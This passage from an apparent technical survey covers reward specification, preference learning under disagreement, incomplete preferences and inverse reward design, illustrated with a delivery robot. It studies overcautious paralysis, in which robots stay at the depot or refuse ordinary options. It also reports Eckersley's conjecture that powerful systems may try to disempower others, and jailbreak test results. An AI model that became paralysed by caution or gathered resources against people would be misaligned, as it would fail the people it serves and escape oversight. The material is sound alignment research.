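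These theorems show that bad value functions can pass a test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked function as not particularly natural. They suggest limiting optimisation instead of relying on tests alone. One way to do this is with a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. If one state in a million has a spike, a quantilizer that picks evenly from the top 1% will land on it once in 10,000 tries on average, whereas a maximiser will always choose it.

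### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make strong optimisation safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and compare two baselines. The first is the best performance an agent can expect if it acts with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would probably fall over. The second is the best performance a highly capable agent can expect if it maximises a reward that contains no such information. They expect the second to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, which lies between the two baselines.

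They prove that a reward function that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1/p) × [V × log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number ε is the average result of maximising an uninformed reward plus half its standard deviation. The bracket reflects the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the designer has to provide for many alternatives.

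With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. Their pessimism depends on these magnitudes, which they argue for but don't measure.

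The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so someone who learns that one noisy route is bad learns nothing about another. Real preferences are not independent in this way, since "don't wake anyone" covers every route. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps if similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable. How far ordinary generalisation would reduce the requirement is an open problem.

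Their last theorem is more encouraging. They limit the agent by making it maximise

λ × expected reward − distance from a harmless starting policy

where λ sets the pressure to optimise. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a reward function and a value of λ that lead to a better result than the uninformed agent's, as long as some of the harmless policies may be better than others. The motor shows why. A robot that may depart only slightly from its normal setting might save two minutes and leave the designer 1.25 minutes better off, although its formula ignores noise. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ. Developers already apply limits of this sort when they keep a language model close to its original version during training or stop training early.

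### One score for many people

A value can also be lost when people did express it in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the model that learns from them, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, the day of the week or a passing error.

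The usual learning method gives each option a score and predicts that a beats b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)). As the example of near-copies showed, these scores rank options by their average win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this remains true with hidden context, so the method ranks options as a voting rule called the Borda count does, by the sum of their win rates against the others. (They use an average instead of a sum, which gives the same order.) At the best fit, each option's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

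Suppose half the annotators rank three options X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every option wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so all three have a Borda count of 1 and the model gives them equal scores. Every annotator strictly prefers one option in every pair, but the scores are the same as if they were all indifferent. This is a value collapse, and it resembles what happens when one person repeatedly chooses between incomparable routes.

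Unequal groups can produce a stranger result. Suppose that 60% rank the options X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Option | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Y gets the highest score, although most people rank X first. The learned order, Y, X, Z, matches neither group's ranking. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of how to model judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that this can happen when a single reward averages over many cultures.

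There is a case for Y, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank X last. But the developers never decided to use this voting rule, and it has known weaknesses. Without Z in the comparisons, X would have won by 60% to 40%. The majority could also make X win by falsely claiming to rank the options X, Z, Y, which would change the counts to 1.2 for X, 0.8 for Y and 1.0 for Z.

Values that everybody shares are less likely to lose their influence through averaging. If every group prefers one option to another, the preferred option wins at least as often against any third option, so it has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on pairs that every group ranks the same way. A shared dislike of noise would still affect the averaged ranking, provided that the robot's software records noise.

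### Strong preferences and small ones

Each win counts the same, however strongly the person prefers the winner. Suppose that C is one second faster than B, but C wakes people in the 40% of houses that aren't empty, which is as bad as a ten-minute delay. Customers with empty houses prefer C by one second, and the rest prefer B by almost ten minutes. If the data don't record which houses are empty, C wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although on average it is worse by the equivalent of about a four-minute delay.

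Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though the students who need the money lose much more from this than the majority gains.

An option's Borda count is its average percentile over all contexts, where its percentile is the share of options it beats in a given context. Expected utility averages the utilities themselves. Percentiles compress extreme values, which hurts a minority with a great deal at stake but also limits the influence of fanatics.

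Learned scores rank options by expected utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. That condition might hold for careless mistakes, but it doesn't hold for noise that matters only on route C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order can differ from the order by average utility even when most people prefer the higher-average option in every pair. No algorithm can always fix this, because even unlimited comparisons without their context don't contain enough information to recover average utilities.

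### Learning a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, every option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

chance that a beats b = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

with Φ as in the earlier model of human error. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, the spread is supposed to represent hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not vanish as the data grow. A summary figure, r², gives the share of all variation in scores that the options' recorded features explain. A low r² suggests that hidden context matters.

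Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its number. Each of the others is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on an unrecorded coin toss, so its average value is also its number. Option 0.9 is therefore better on average than option 0.7, but its average percentile is 0.5, while option 0.7's is 0.8. Standard learning followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, while the new method correctly gave wide distributions to the options that depended on the coin.

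They then used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models weren't given the criterion used for each pair. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

| Method | Training data | Prefers the unsafe answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
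|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions compare answers by their 1st-percentile scores, which each answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. This 1st-percentile score is about −0.3 for the unsafe answer and 0.3 for the safe one, so the safe answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

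All of the improvement came from this caution. Without it, both versions scored the unsafe answer higher more often than the standard model did. The experiment tested only how the models scored existing answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave, and the jailbreaks date from 2023.

The r² values fell as expected when the researchers mixed the two criteria. For the version with means and spreads, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. For the version with a list of scores, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A drop within one version is informative, but no fixed value of r² marks the presence of conflicting objectives, since 0.53 occurred both with mixed criteria and with harmlessness alone.

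### Measuring the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a weakness in the version with means and spreads. Doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, as does adding a constant to every μ. Neither change affects r² or the order of the cautious scores. But the width of a distribution has no meaning by itself, because a standard deviation of 2 in one trained model may mean the same as 1 in another.

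The problem is worse for the two equal groups with opposite rankings. All their comparisons split evenly, so the means must be equal, but any widths will fit. The same is true if every annotator considers the options equal and tosses a coin. In both cases r² is zero, and the method can't distinguish complete disagreement from complete indifference.

Fang and colleagues propose asking about answers one at a time as well as in pairs. Each answer gets two more labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. They prove that if an answer's scores follow a normal distribution, the shares of judgements above the two thresholds always determine its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both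 about 1. If 98% put it above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 0.5. Labels like these could also distinguish a route that everyone finds tolerable from one that half the customers love and half hate.

They report that the method consistently beat the alternatives on four datasets whose annotators disagreed, both at modelling preferences and when they used the results to train a chatbot or select its answers. By contrast, they note that Frick (2025) found that a model with means and spreads but no thresholds did about as well as the standard one. However, their own threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, because existing datasets rarely contain such labels from people, so the measured spread may partly reflect another model's judgement.

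### Finding out which value is at stake

Even an accurate spread is a single number that doesn't identify why annotators disagreed. The same σ can result from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, a disagreement between two cultures, different readings of the instructions, or careless annotation. The developer should collect better data if the annotators were careless, but decide how to handle the conflict if their values differ.

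A cautious system treats every wide distribution as a danger, which is appropriate for jailbreaks but not for the college chatbot. Suppose information about the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, and leaving it out is worth 0 to all. Including it has an average value of 1.2 but a worst value of −1, so a cautious system would leave it out, as the standard one did.

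Someone has to examine the disputed cases or record their context to learn which value is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers read the examples with the widest distributions. *AllotNet* instead uses several sets of weights that people can inspect, and recorded information about each case determines how much each set counts. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas by learning how the distribution of preferences changes with recorded circumstances. In its tests, the method predicted choices in unfamiliar circumstances more accurately than four other methods.

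Both methods depend on somebody having recorded the right circumstances. They also don't settle what it would mean to align a system with "the people" when people disagree, a question raised in the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). For example, a model that separates customers who want speed from customers who want quiet still doesn't determine how the robot should drive down a street where both live.

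For the delivery robot, a wide distribution could at least be a sign that a feature is missing. If the software had merged B and C into one record, customers who heard the deliveries would sometimes prefer that record to A+ and sometimes not, for no visible reason. The designer might notice the inconsistency and look for the cause, but she couldn't learn from the record that it was delivery noise.

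## Keeping several objectives open and still choosing

The robot can make tonight's delivery before anyone decides what a plant is worth. Its software can leave the ranking incomplete, keeping every admissible objective and counting one route as better than another only if it is better under all of them. This puts A+ above A but leaves A+ and B unranked, so the software needs another rule to choose between those two.

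### Agreement among all objectives

In standard utility theory, a person who can rank every pair of gambles, and whose rankings meet a few other conditions, acts as if she had a single utility function and preferred the gamble with the higher average utility. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped the requirement that she can rank every pair. In his example, someone prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the gamble to cocoa when those odds are reversed, but won't name the odds at which she would switch.

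Aumann's utility function gives a better gamble a higher number, but a gamble with a higher number isn't necessarily better. In a later note under the same title, Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated. It holds only under extra conditions, such as when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, obtained a result that works in both directions by using a set of utility functions instead of one. Their conditions, in plain words, are:

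- The possible outcomes form a compact set. Any finite list qualifies, and so do all journey times from 0 to 60 minutes.
- Every gamble is at least as good as itself, and if p is at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.
- Comparisons survive small steps. If a series of gambles approaches p, another approaches q, and each gamble in the first series is at least as good as its partner in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

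Under these conditions there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when average u(p) ≥ average u(q) for every u in U

As in Wang's ensemble, two gambles are equal if every function ties them and unranked if the functions conflict.

Different sets of formulas can represent the same preferences. If the robot's formulas with w = 0.5 and w = 2.5 rank two routes the same way, every formula with a w in between does too. Adding those formulas to the set therefore changes nothing, and the software has to check only the two ends of the range. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from redundancies of this kind.

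*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds that, in more general settings, a weaker continuity condition is enough when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions but not when it has uncountably many. A robot with a finite list of routes doesn't have this problem.

The theorem shows that an engineer can use a set of utility functions to represent any incomplete preferences that meet the conditions. It doesn't specify which functions belong in the set. If none of them has a term for noise, B and C still tie, but adding one function that penalizes noise is enough to rank B above C.

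### Disagreement about facts as well as values

The robot's objectives may also come with different beliefs. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody is at home and that waking them is as bad as a 10-minute delay. Another thinks the chance is 90% but that waking them is only as bad as a 1-minute delay. The expected harm from noise is then 1 minute for the first engineer and 0.9 minutes for the second, so both would choose C over B if C were 1.5 minutes faster. A programmer who averages their beliefs and their values gets a 50% chance of a 5.5-minute harm. That is an expected harm of 2.75 minutes, so the programmer would reject C even though both engineers prefer it.

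Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) describe a general result of this kind in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree about at least one pair of prizes, no compromise respects all the strict preferences they share, and only their two original combinations of beliefs and values do. The software should therefore store each engineer's beliefs and values as a pair.

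Seidenfeld and colleagues also distinguish indifference from incomparability. In their theory, two gambles are indifferent only if replacing one with the other inside a larger gamble never affects how that larger gamble compares with anything else. This condition generalizes the small-improvement test.

### Choosing among the remaining routes

Suppose the programmer is confident that w lies between 0.5 and 2.5. A route's regret under a given w is how far it falls short of the best route under that w.

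| Route | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 2.5 | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −20 | −20 | 4 |
| A+ | −11 | −19 | −19 | 3 |
| B | −16 | −16 | −16 | 5 |
| C | −16 | −16 | −16 | 5 |

Unanimity removes A because A+ is a minute better at every w. It keeps both A+ and B because A+ is 5 minutes better than B at one end of the range and 3 minutes worse at the other.

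To rule out C, somebody has to make the objectives count noise. If waking the household is as bad as a delay of n minutes, C scores −16 − n and B beats it for every positive n, so nobody has to estimate n. If n might also be zero, B is still better under Dubra and colleagues' definition, because it scores at least as high as C on every objective and higher on some. Seidenfeld and colleagues require B to score strictly higher on every objective, so a single objective with n = 0 would keep C as an option. Under both definitions, somebody has to judge that noise is never welcome. If C were a second faster than B, they would also have to judge that n is more than a second.

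The worst-case rule then picks the route with the highest worst utility, which is B (−16, against −19 for A+). This amounts to assuming that an opponent will pick the objective after seeing the route, so how much better A+ might have been doesn't count. Minimax regret, the rule that Lazzati and Metelli use, picks the route whose largest regret is smallest, which is A+ (3, against 5 for B). It counts a missed gain as heavily as a harm, so a guaranteed −16 has a regret of 5 when −11 was available.

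A programmer who is willing to assign probabilities to the values of w can maximise average utility instead. If all values from 0.5 to 2.5 are equally likely, A+ averages −15 and B −16, so the robot takes A+. This rule gives the same result as fixing w at its average, 1.5, so it isn't cautious.

The software can also leave the choice to a person. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, propose shopping software that removes the offers a buyer would clearly reject and returns a short list. Their example is Bob, who can't choose between private piano lessons with one teacher and a class of three with another until he has attended a trial lesson. If he thought the offers were equal, he could toss a coin instead. A short list also lets people use preferences that nobody programmed. If the robot's software showed its designer A+, B and C, she might notice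 that C is noisy, even though the formula has no term for noise.

### Options that no objective favours

If we eliminate a route only when another single route beats it at every w, we can keep a route that is never best. Suppose route D takes 11 minutes and crushes three plants. It beats A+ only when w is above 2 and beats B only when w is below about 1.67, so it is never the best of the three. But neither A+ nor B beats it at every w, so D stays. D would even be the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 2.5.

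A robot that can choose at random can do better than D by taking A+ three times in four and B otherwise. This plan averages 10.75 minutes and three crushed plants, a quarter of a minute better than D at every w, so the theorem about gambles rules out D in favour of the random plan.

Bonatti and colleagues would not accept this. Under one of their axioms, a mixture of options can be better than another mixture only if some option in the first is better than some option in the second. They find it odd to prefer one mixture to another when the options in them can't be compared. But the random plan does better than D on average under every admissible objective, so rejecting it would give up 15 seconds per delivery for no benefit. The axiom makes more sense for a single delivery, if the designer cares about the actual outcome rather than the average.

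### Treating a written reward as evidence

So far the range of w has come from the programmer. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, showed how a robot could infer a range from the reward that its designer wrote. The idea is that a designer tests her reward in some particular setting, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants there and poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. The method has four steps:

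1. Record the reward that the designer wrote and the practice map for which she wrote it.
2. Assume that she was more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces on that map is good by her true objective. The probability is proportional to e^(β × true value of that behaviour), where a larger β means a more reliable designer.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the probability of each possible true objective.
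4. On a new map, draw a sample of objectives from this distribution and choose a plan that does well under the worst of them.

Suppose the practice map has only A+ and a slow route that takes 20 minutes and spares the plants. The designer could write w = 1, which makes the robot take A+, or w = 3, which makes it take the slow route. She writes w = 1. The table shows what the robot should infer when β is 1 and its prior gives equal probability to a true w of 1, 2.5 or 4.

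| True w | A+ | Slow route | Chance that she writes w = 1 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 | −20 | 99.9% | 57.5% |
| 2.5 | −19 | −20 | 73.1% | 42.1% |
| 4 | −25 | −20 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The designer wrote w = 1, but the robot still assigns a fairly high probability to w = 2.5, because a designer with that objective would also have wanted A+ on the practice map. The inference nearly rules out w = 4. The robot learns nothing about noise, since neither practice route was noisy, so any noise penalty that was plausible before is still plausible. The average w is about 1.64, so on the map with A+ and B, a robot that maximises average utility would take A+. A robot that plans for the worst objective in its sample will take B if the sample includes w = 2.5.

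### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot has to reach a target while staying off the grass. The practice maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The new maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not thought about. The researchers measured how often the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava but no evidence about what weight that feature should have. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain on the practice maps, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

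The harder versions had no lava feature, and the robot saw each square as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers fitted a formula to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. Many other formulas produced the same behaviour on the practice maps but gave lava very different scores, so planning for the worst of those scores kept the robot away from lava.

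The paper presents the results as bar charts without exact figures. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in these tests, but all the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier gave lava one of these familiar labels before the robot scored it. Merging alternatives too early caused this value collapse, and uncertainty about the weights can't fully repair it.

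The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They also note that the method can't work well unless the set of possible objectives includes a good approximation of the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe another problem with planning for the worst in their appendix. The result depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If the programmer measures every route relative to A+, then A+ always scores 0 and B scores between −5 and 3, so the worst-case rule picks A+. Measured relative to B, A+ scores between −3 and 5, and the rule picks B. The option at zero wins unless another is better under every objective. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average behaviour on the practice maps worked best, probably because the new maps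 were similar. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Choosing what to ask the designer

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the software ask a series of questions instead of relying on one finished reward. In their example, Alice is teaching an agent to buy flights. She tells it to consider price and number of stops, and it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. The agent never picks an overnight flight, so she forgets to mention that she dislikes them. Her formula shows only which of the listed flights is best.

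The software therefore asks her to choose between two formulas that both ignore stops. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparing formulas in pairs, including poor ones, can reveal much more than picking the best formula. With ten formulas, picking the best has only ten possible results, while enough pairwise comparisons can distinguish more than 3.6 million rankings.

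The software picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the true objective were known

The second term prevents the software from asking questions she would answer almost at random, because such answers are hard to predict but reveal little. In a second type of question, the software fixes most of the weights and she adjusts one or a few of the others.

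Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five randomly chosen questions, offering a few formulas per question led to better choices on new problems than the original method. Questions with many formulas did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour on the practice problem. But the method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the practice problem, so it would not have learned that lava is dangerous or that noise matters.

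*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed this by asking the same question about several maps that the robot encounters in use, and planning cautiously in the meantime. In a 12-by-12 grid, the method identified the true objective after 10 to 30 answers. The version with a single practice map came close after about 50 but never identified it exactly. When new features kept appearing, Liampas's method needed about 40. These answers came from a program that knew the true objective, and Liampas notes that real people would find the questions harder. The cautious robot also tended to stay near its starting point while still uncertain, a failure he calls "blindness to success".

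Recent work, such as Lazzati and Metelli's robust method from 2025 and the score distributions that Fang and colleagues extended in 2026, has kept the uncertainty and caution but relies on people's feedback. Inverse reward design instead starts from a reward that someone wrote and the setting they wrote it for, so it remains useful for any developer who writes a formula or rule with particular cases in mind.

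### An argument from impossibility theorems

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some AI systems should never have a complete objective, even if their designers have unlimited time to write one. He has in mind systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate medical care or assess defendants. His argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions:

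1. There is a population of very happy people, H, that is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everyone in H happier and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make the outcome worse. Call the result M.
3. If the added group is large enough, some equal population of the same size as M, in which everyone is slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good as M. Call it L. Lives in L can be barely worth living.
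4. If everyone in an equal population is better off than everyone in another equal population of the same size, the first is better. A slightly happier version of L, called L+, is therefore better than L.

In a complete ranking, M is at least as good as H, L is at least as good as M, and L+ is better than L, so L+ is better than H. But lives in L+ can still be barely worth living, so the first condition requires H to be at least as good as L+. No complete ranking can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

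Eckersley proposes leaving some of these comparisons open. He proves that at least two of the four must be open. If only the comparison between H and L+ were open, the other three would still imply that L+ is better.

His second version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition has a probability of 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, the bound is 1/n.

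These proofs show that a complete ranking has to violate a condition that many people accept. Some philosophers respond by rejecting one of the conditions, and the proofs don't show that leaving comparisons open is better. Eckersley replies that people disagree too much about which condition to reject, and that building one answer into a system would be irresponsible. This argument is reasonable, but it relies more on the disagreement than on the theorem, so it would apply equally to any deep dispute about values, whether or not the values lead to a cycle.

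Leaving a comparison open also satisfies a condition only weakly. If someone is sure that H is at least as good as L+, a ranking that doesn't compare the two leaves that judgement out. The system may still have to choose between them, and Eckersley accepts that none of the ways it could respond is ideal. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random, look for a clearly better action or study the question further. He also lists treating the open options as equally good, which could bring back the contradictions that arose when A, A+ and B all tied.

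Probabilities make it easier to act but can recreate the cycle. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 75% chance of being correct. One rule Eckersley suggests is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise to ask. If the required margin is below 50 percentage points, a system that faces the four pairs one at a time will follow all four conditions, and its choices will form a cycle. A larger margin prevents this by making the system ask every time.

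The delivery robot example doesn't support the argument, because the designer's statements about time and plants are consistent. Her ranking is incomplete only because she hasn't said how to trade one for the other, and she could do that without giving up any principle.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives won't, unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful under unanimity, because all the admissible objectives may agree on actions that give the system more resources. For example, a larger battery helps the robot whatever a plant is worth, and uncertainty about w would give it no reason to leave other robots a fair share of the chargers.

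### How a wide set leads to paralysis

Requiring every objective to agree leaves fewer pairs of options ranked as the set of objectives grows. Suppose options have d independent features, each option in a pair is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, and the weights can be any positive numbers. One option is unanimously better only if it is ahead on every feature, so the chance that a random pair can be ranked is 1 in 2^(d−1). That is 50% with two features, about 6% with five, and about 0.2% with ten. Features in real problems are often correlated, which can raise these figures, and limiting the weights raises them too. But if a designer adds every feature that might matter and sets no limits on the weights, the system will be able to rank very few pairs.

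A cautious rule doesn't solve this problem, because the most extreme objectives determine its choice. If w has no upper limit, the worst-case utility of A+ has no lower limit, and the robot will drive any distance to save one plant. If every unfamiliar feature might be disastrous, the robot's best plan may be to stay at the depot. Staying there is safe only if a missed delivery does no harm, which the designer may not have specified either.

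### Hidden completions

The choice rule can settle the judgement that the set of objectives was supposed to leave open. Every route's utility falls or stays the same as w rises, so the worst case is always w = 2.5, and the worst-case rule ranks the routes exactly as a formula with w fixed at 2.5 does. When minimax regret compares only A+ and B, it gives the same choice as fixing w at the midpoint of its range. For a range from a to b that includes the crossing point, the largest regret is 4b − 7 for A+ and 7 − 4a for B, so the rule picks A+ when a + b is below 3.5, or equivalently when the midpoint is below 1.75.

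A small change to the range can therefore change the route. Minimax regret picks A+ when the range is 0.5 to 2.5, with a midpoint of 1.5, but picks B when the range is 1 to 3, as in the earlier example, with a midpoint of 2. The worst-case rule picks B for both ranges if the programmer measures utility in minutes. If the programmer measures it in plants, the rule picks A+ for the range from 0.5 to 2.5.

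Minimax regret also depends on which routes are available. If A+ is closed, the largest regret is 4 for both A and B, so they tie. Opening A+ raises B's largest regret to 5 and leaves A's at 4, so A now ranks above B even though the robot would never take A while A+ is open.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2026), in *Cautious Expected Utility*, describe a worst-case rule for valuing gambles over money. For each utility function in a set, take the certain sum that would be as good as the gamble. The gamble's value is the lowest of these sums. They prove that preferences follow such a rule exactly when four conditions hold, one of which is that the preferences rank every pair of gambles. A person who starts with several conflicting utility functions and applies this rule therefore ends up with complete preferences.

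Even so, software that keeps the set can report that A lost because A+ is better at every admissible w. It can also report that A+ lost to B only because the programmer chose the worst-case rule and a range that extends above 1.75. The designer can then check both choices.

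## Whether leaving options unranked leads to inconsistent choices

A robot that leaves routes unranked may make a series of choices that each seem acceptable but together leave it worse off. A series of offers that exploits this is known as a money pump. Suppose a dispatcher has assigned the robot route A+ and offers it two swaps:

1. The robot may give up A+ for B. The designer hasn't ranked them, so it accepts.
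2. It may then give up B for A. The designer hasn't ranked these either, so it accepts again.

The robot now has route A, which is a minute slower than A+. If it accepts each of the two unranked swaps half the time, it ends up with the slower route one time in four. The dispatcher could then offer A+ back in exchange for a half-minute detour, which the robot would accept, and repeat the swaps.

A complete ranking prevents the robot from swapping A+ for B and then B for A. If B is at least as good as A+, it is better than A, so the robot refuses the second swap. If B is worse than A+, the robot refuses the first.

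A robot with an incomplete ranking can protect itself by swapping only for something better, but then it misses opportunities. If it holds A, it will refuse B, even if the dispatcher would later have offered A+ for B.

### Completing a ranking by contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that missed opportunities like this give a system a reason to complete its ranking. In its example, John and David share a pizza. They receive three random offers to trade it for one with a different topping, and accept only if both prefer the new topping.

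John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up his veto. The table gives John's and David's utilities and the chance of ending with each topping, assuming the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings.

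| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance in 64, no contract | Both always give up the veto | David gives up his veto with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Without a contract, each man's utility averages 3.23. If both always give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 3.34 but David's rises only to 3.25, because David gets anchovy less often. With other offers, David could end up worse off than without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the contract random. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3, anchovy is as likely as without a contract. The only change is that a probability of 3/64 shifts from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises both averages to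 3.28.

They claim that a similar contract is possible whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, as with A+, A and B. If a ranking contains no such trio, treating the options in each unranked pair as equal gives a consistent utility function. They conclude that a system free to make contracts or modify itself will end up maximising a single utility function.

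The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell discuss:

- John and David ignore future offers when they trade, but consider them when they write the contract. This could describe a short-sighted system whose designer, or training process, looks ahead on its behalf.
- They agree about how likely each offer is. Otherwise, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.
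- They can enforce the contract, and bargaining over its terms doesn't break down.
- Both kinds of swap can occur. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to someone holding anchovy, David's promise is worth nothing to John.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous. The most important assumption is that traders ignore future offers, since traders who can foresee a useful sequence of swaps could plan to make those swaps without completing their ranking.

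### Planning around the pump

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, for leaving options unranked without choosing inconsistently. At each step, the AI considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that is worse than another. Among those left, it avoids any that is worse than a plan that was available earlier.

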